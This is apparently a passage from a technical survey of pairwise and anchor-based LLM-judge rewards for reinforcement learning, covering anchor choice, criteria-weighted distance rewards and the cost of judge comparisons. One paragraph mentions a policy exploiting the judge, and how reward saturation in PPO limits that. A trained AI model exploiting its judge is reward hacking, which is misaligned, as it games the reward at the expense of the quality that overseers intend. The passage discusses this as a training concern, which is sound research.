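| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
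| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Surprisingly, the worst of five answers made a better anchor than a random one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to consistency. A random answer may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, so the standard to beat changes from prompt to prompt. The score fell slightly beyond 30 candidates, perhaps because the scalar model increasingly selected answers it overrated. Using eight anchors, as *RRC* does, should also even out their quality without having to select them.

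Xu and colleagues also see a benefit in saturation. Once a response clearly beats its anchor, further improvement hardly raises the reward, so PPO largely stops optimizing on that prompt and is less likely to exploit the judge. GRPO would largely lose this protection because it enlarges the small reward differences that remain.

### Comparing responses on separate criteria

Shen and colleagues try to get more information from each comparison than a single winner. For every prompt, a language model writes three to five criteria, and the judge compares each pair of responses on each criterion. The results form a table with one row per response and one column per criterion. Each cell gives the share of comparisons that the response won on that criterion.

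The method then weights the columns. A criterion gets more weight if the responses differ widely on it, and less if it mostly repeats another criterion. The weights also depend on the importance the language model assigned to each criterion when writing it.

Finally, the method constructs an ideal response from the best weighted value in each column and an anti-ideal one from the worst values. The reward is

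distance from anti-ideal / (distance from ideal + distance from anti-ideal)

In one group of eight love poems, the best poem was 0.013 from the ideal and 0.232 from the anti-ideal, which gave it a reward of 0.95. The weakest got 0.07. Unlike group wins, these rewards can be unevenly spaced even when no responses tie on any criterion, because a response can win on one criterion and lose on another.

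The method averaged 63.0 on the four benchmarks, compared with 61.8 for group wins. This 1.2-point gain depends on the distance formula. When Shen and colleagues instead took a weighted average of the same table, the policy scored 59.8, below group wins based on one overall verdict. As in the team's other comparisons, the training judge also scored the benchmarks.

### What the comparisons cost

Comparing every pair in a group of m responses takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, which grows quadratically with m. Wang and colleagues give this formula but describe its growth as m log m, which understates how quickly it grows. They also present anchors as the less computationally demanding option. With n anchors, the judge makes m × n comparisons, which is fewer only when n is less than (m − 1)/2.

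| Responses per prompt | Group comparisons | Comparisons with eight anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 64 |
| 16 | 120 | 128 |
| 32 | 496 | 256 |

In the main experiments, with eight responses and eight anchors, the anchor method made more than twice as many comparisons as the other method. With eight votes per comparison, the totals are 512 judgements per prompt for the anchor method and 224 for the other.

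Training with anchors was still faster, at 10.6 hours against 13.2 without voting. Wang and colleagues note that they prepare the anchors in advance, which takes about an hour on 16 GPUs, but this doesn't explain the difference because group wins need no anchors. One possible reason is that the judge can compare a response with the anchors as soon as the policy finishes writing it, whereas a comparison within the group has to wait for both responses.

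Yang and colleagues also found that the number of queries is a poor guide to training time. Scoring eight reports separately took 8 queries per prompt and 11.5 hours of training. A single knockout took 7 queries but 59.7 hours, and a second knockout added only about 3 hours. Comparing every pair took 28 queries and 88.6 hours.

Developers can reduce the number of queries further. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides each group into random pairs and judges each pair in both orders, so eight responses need only eight queries. It leaves a pair out of the update if the two verdicts disagree, which avoids training the policy on differences that the judge can't detect reliably. However, because the pairs are random, even the second-best response in a group loses if it is paired with the best.

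Shen and colleagues' method made 112 queries per group with a separate query for each criterion, and used 2 billion judge tokens over the training run. Putting all the criteria in each query cut this to 28 queries and 0.52 billion tokens, and the average score fell only from 63.0 to 62.2. Group wins used 0.58 billion tokens and scored 61.8. Methods that scored each response separately used 0.07 billion tokens, and the best of them reached 57.4.
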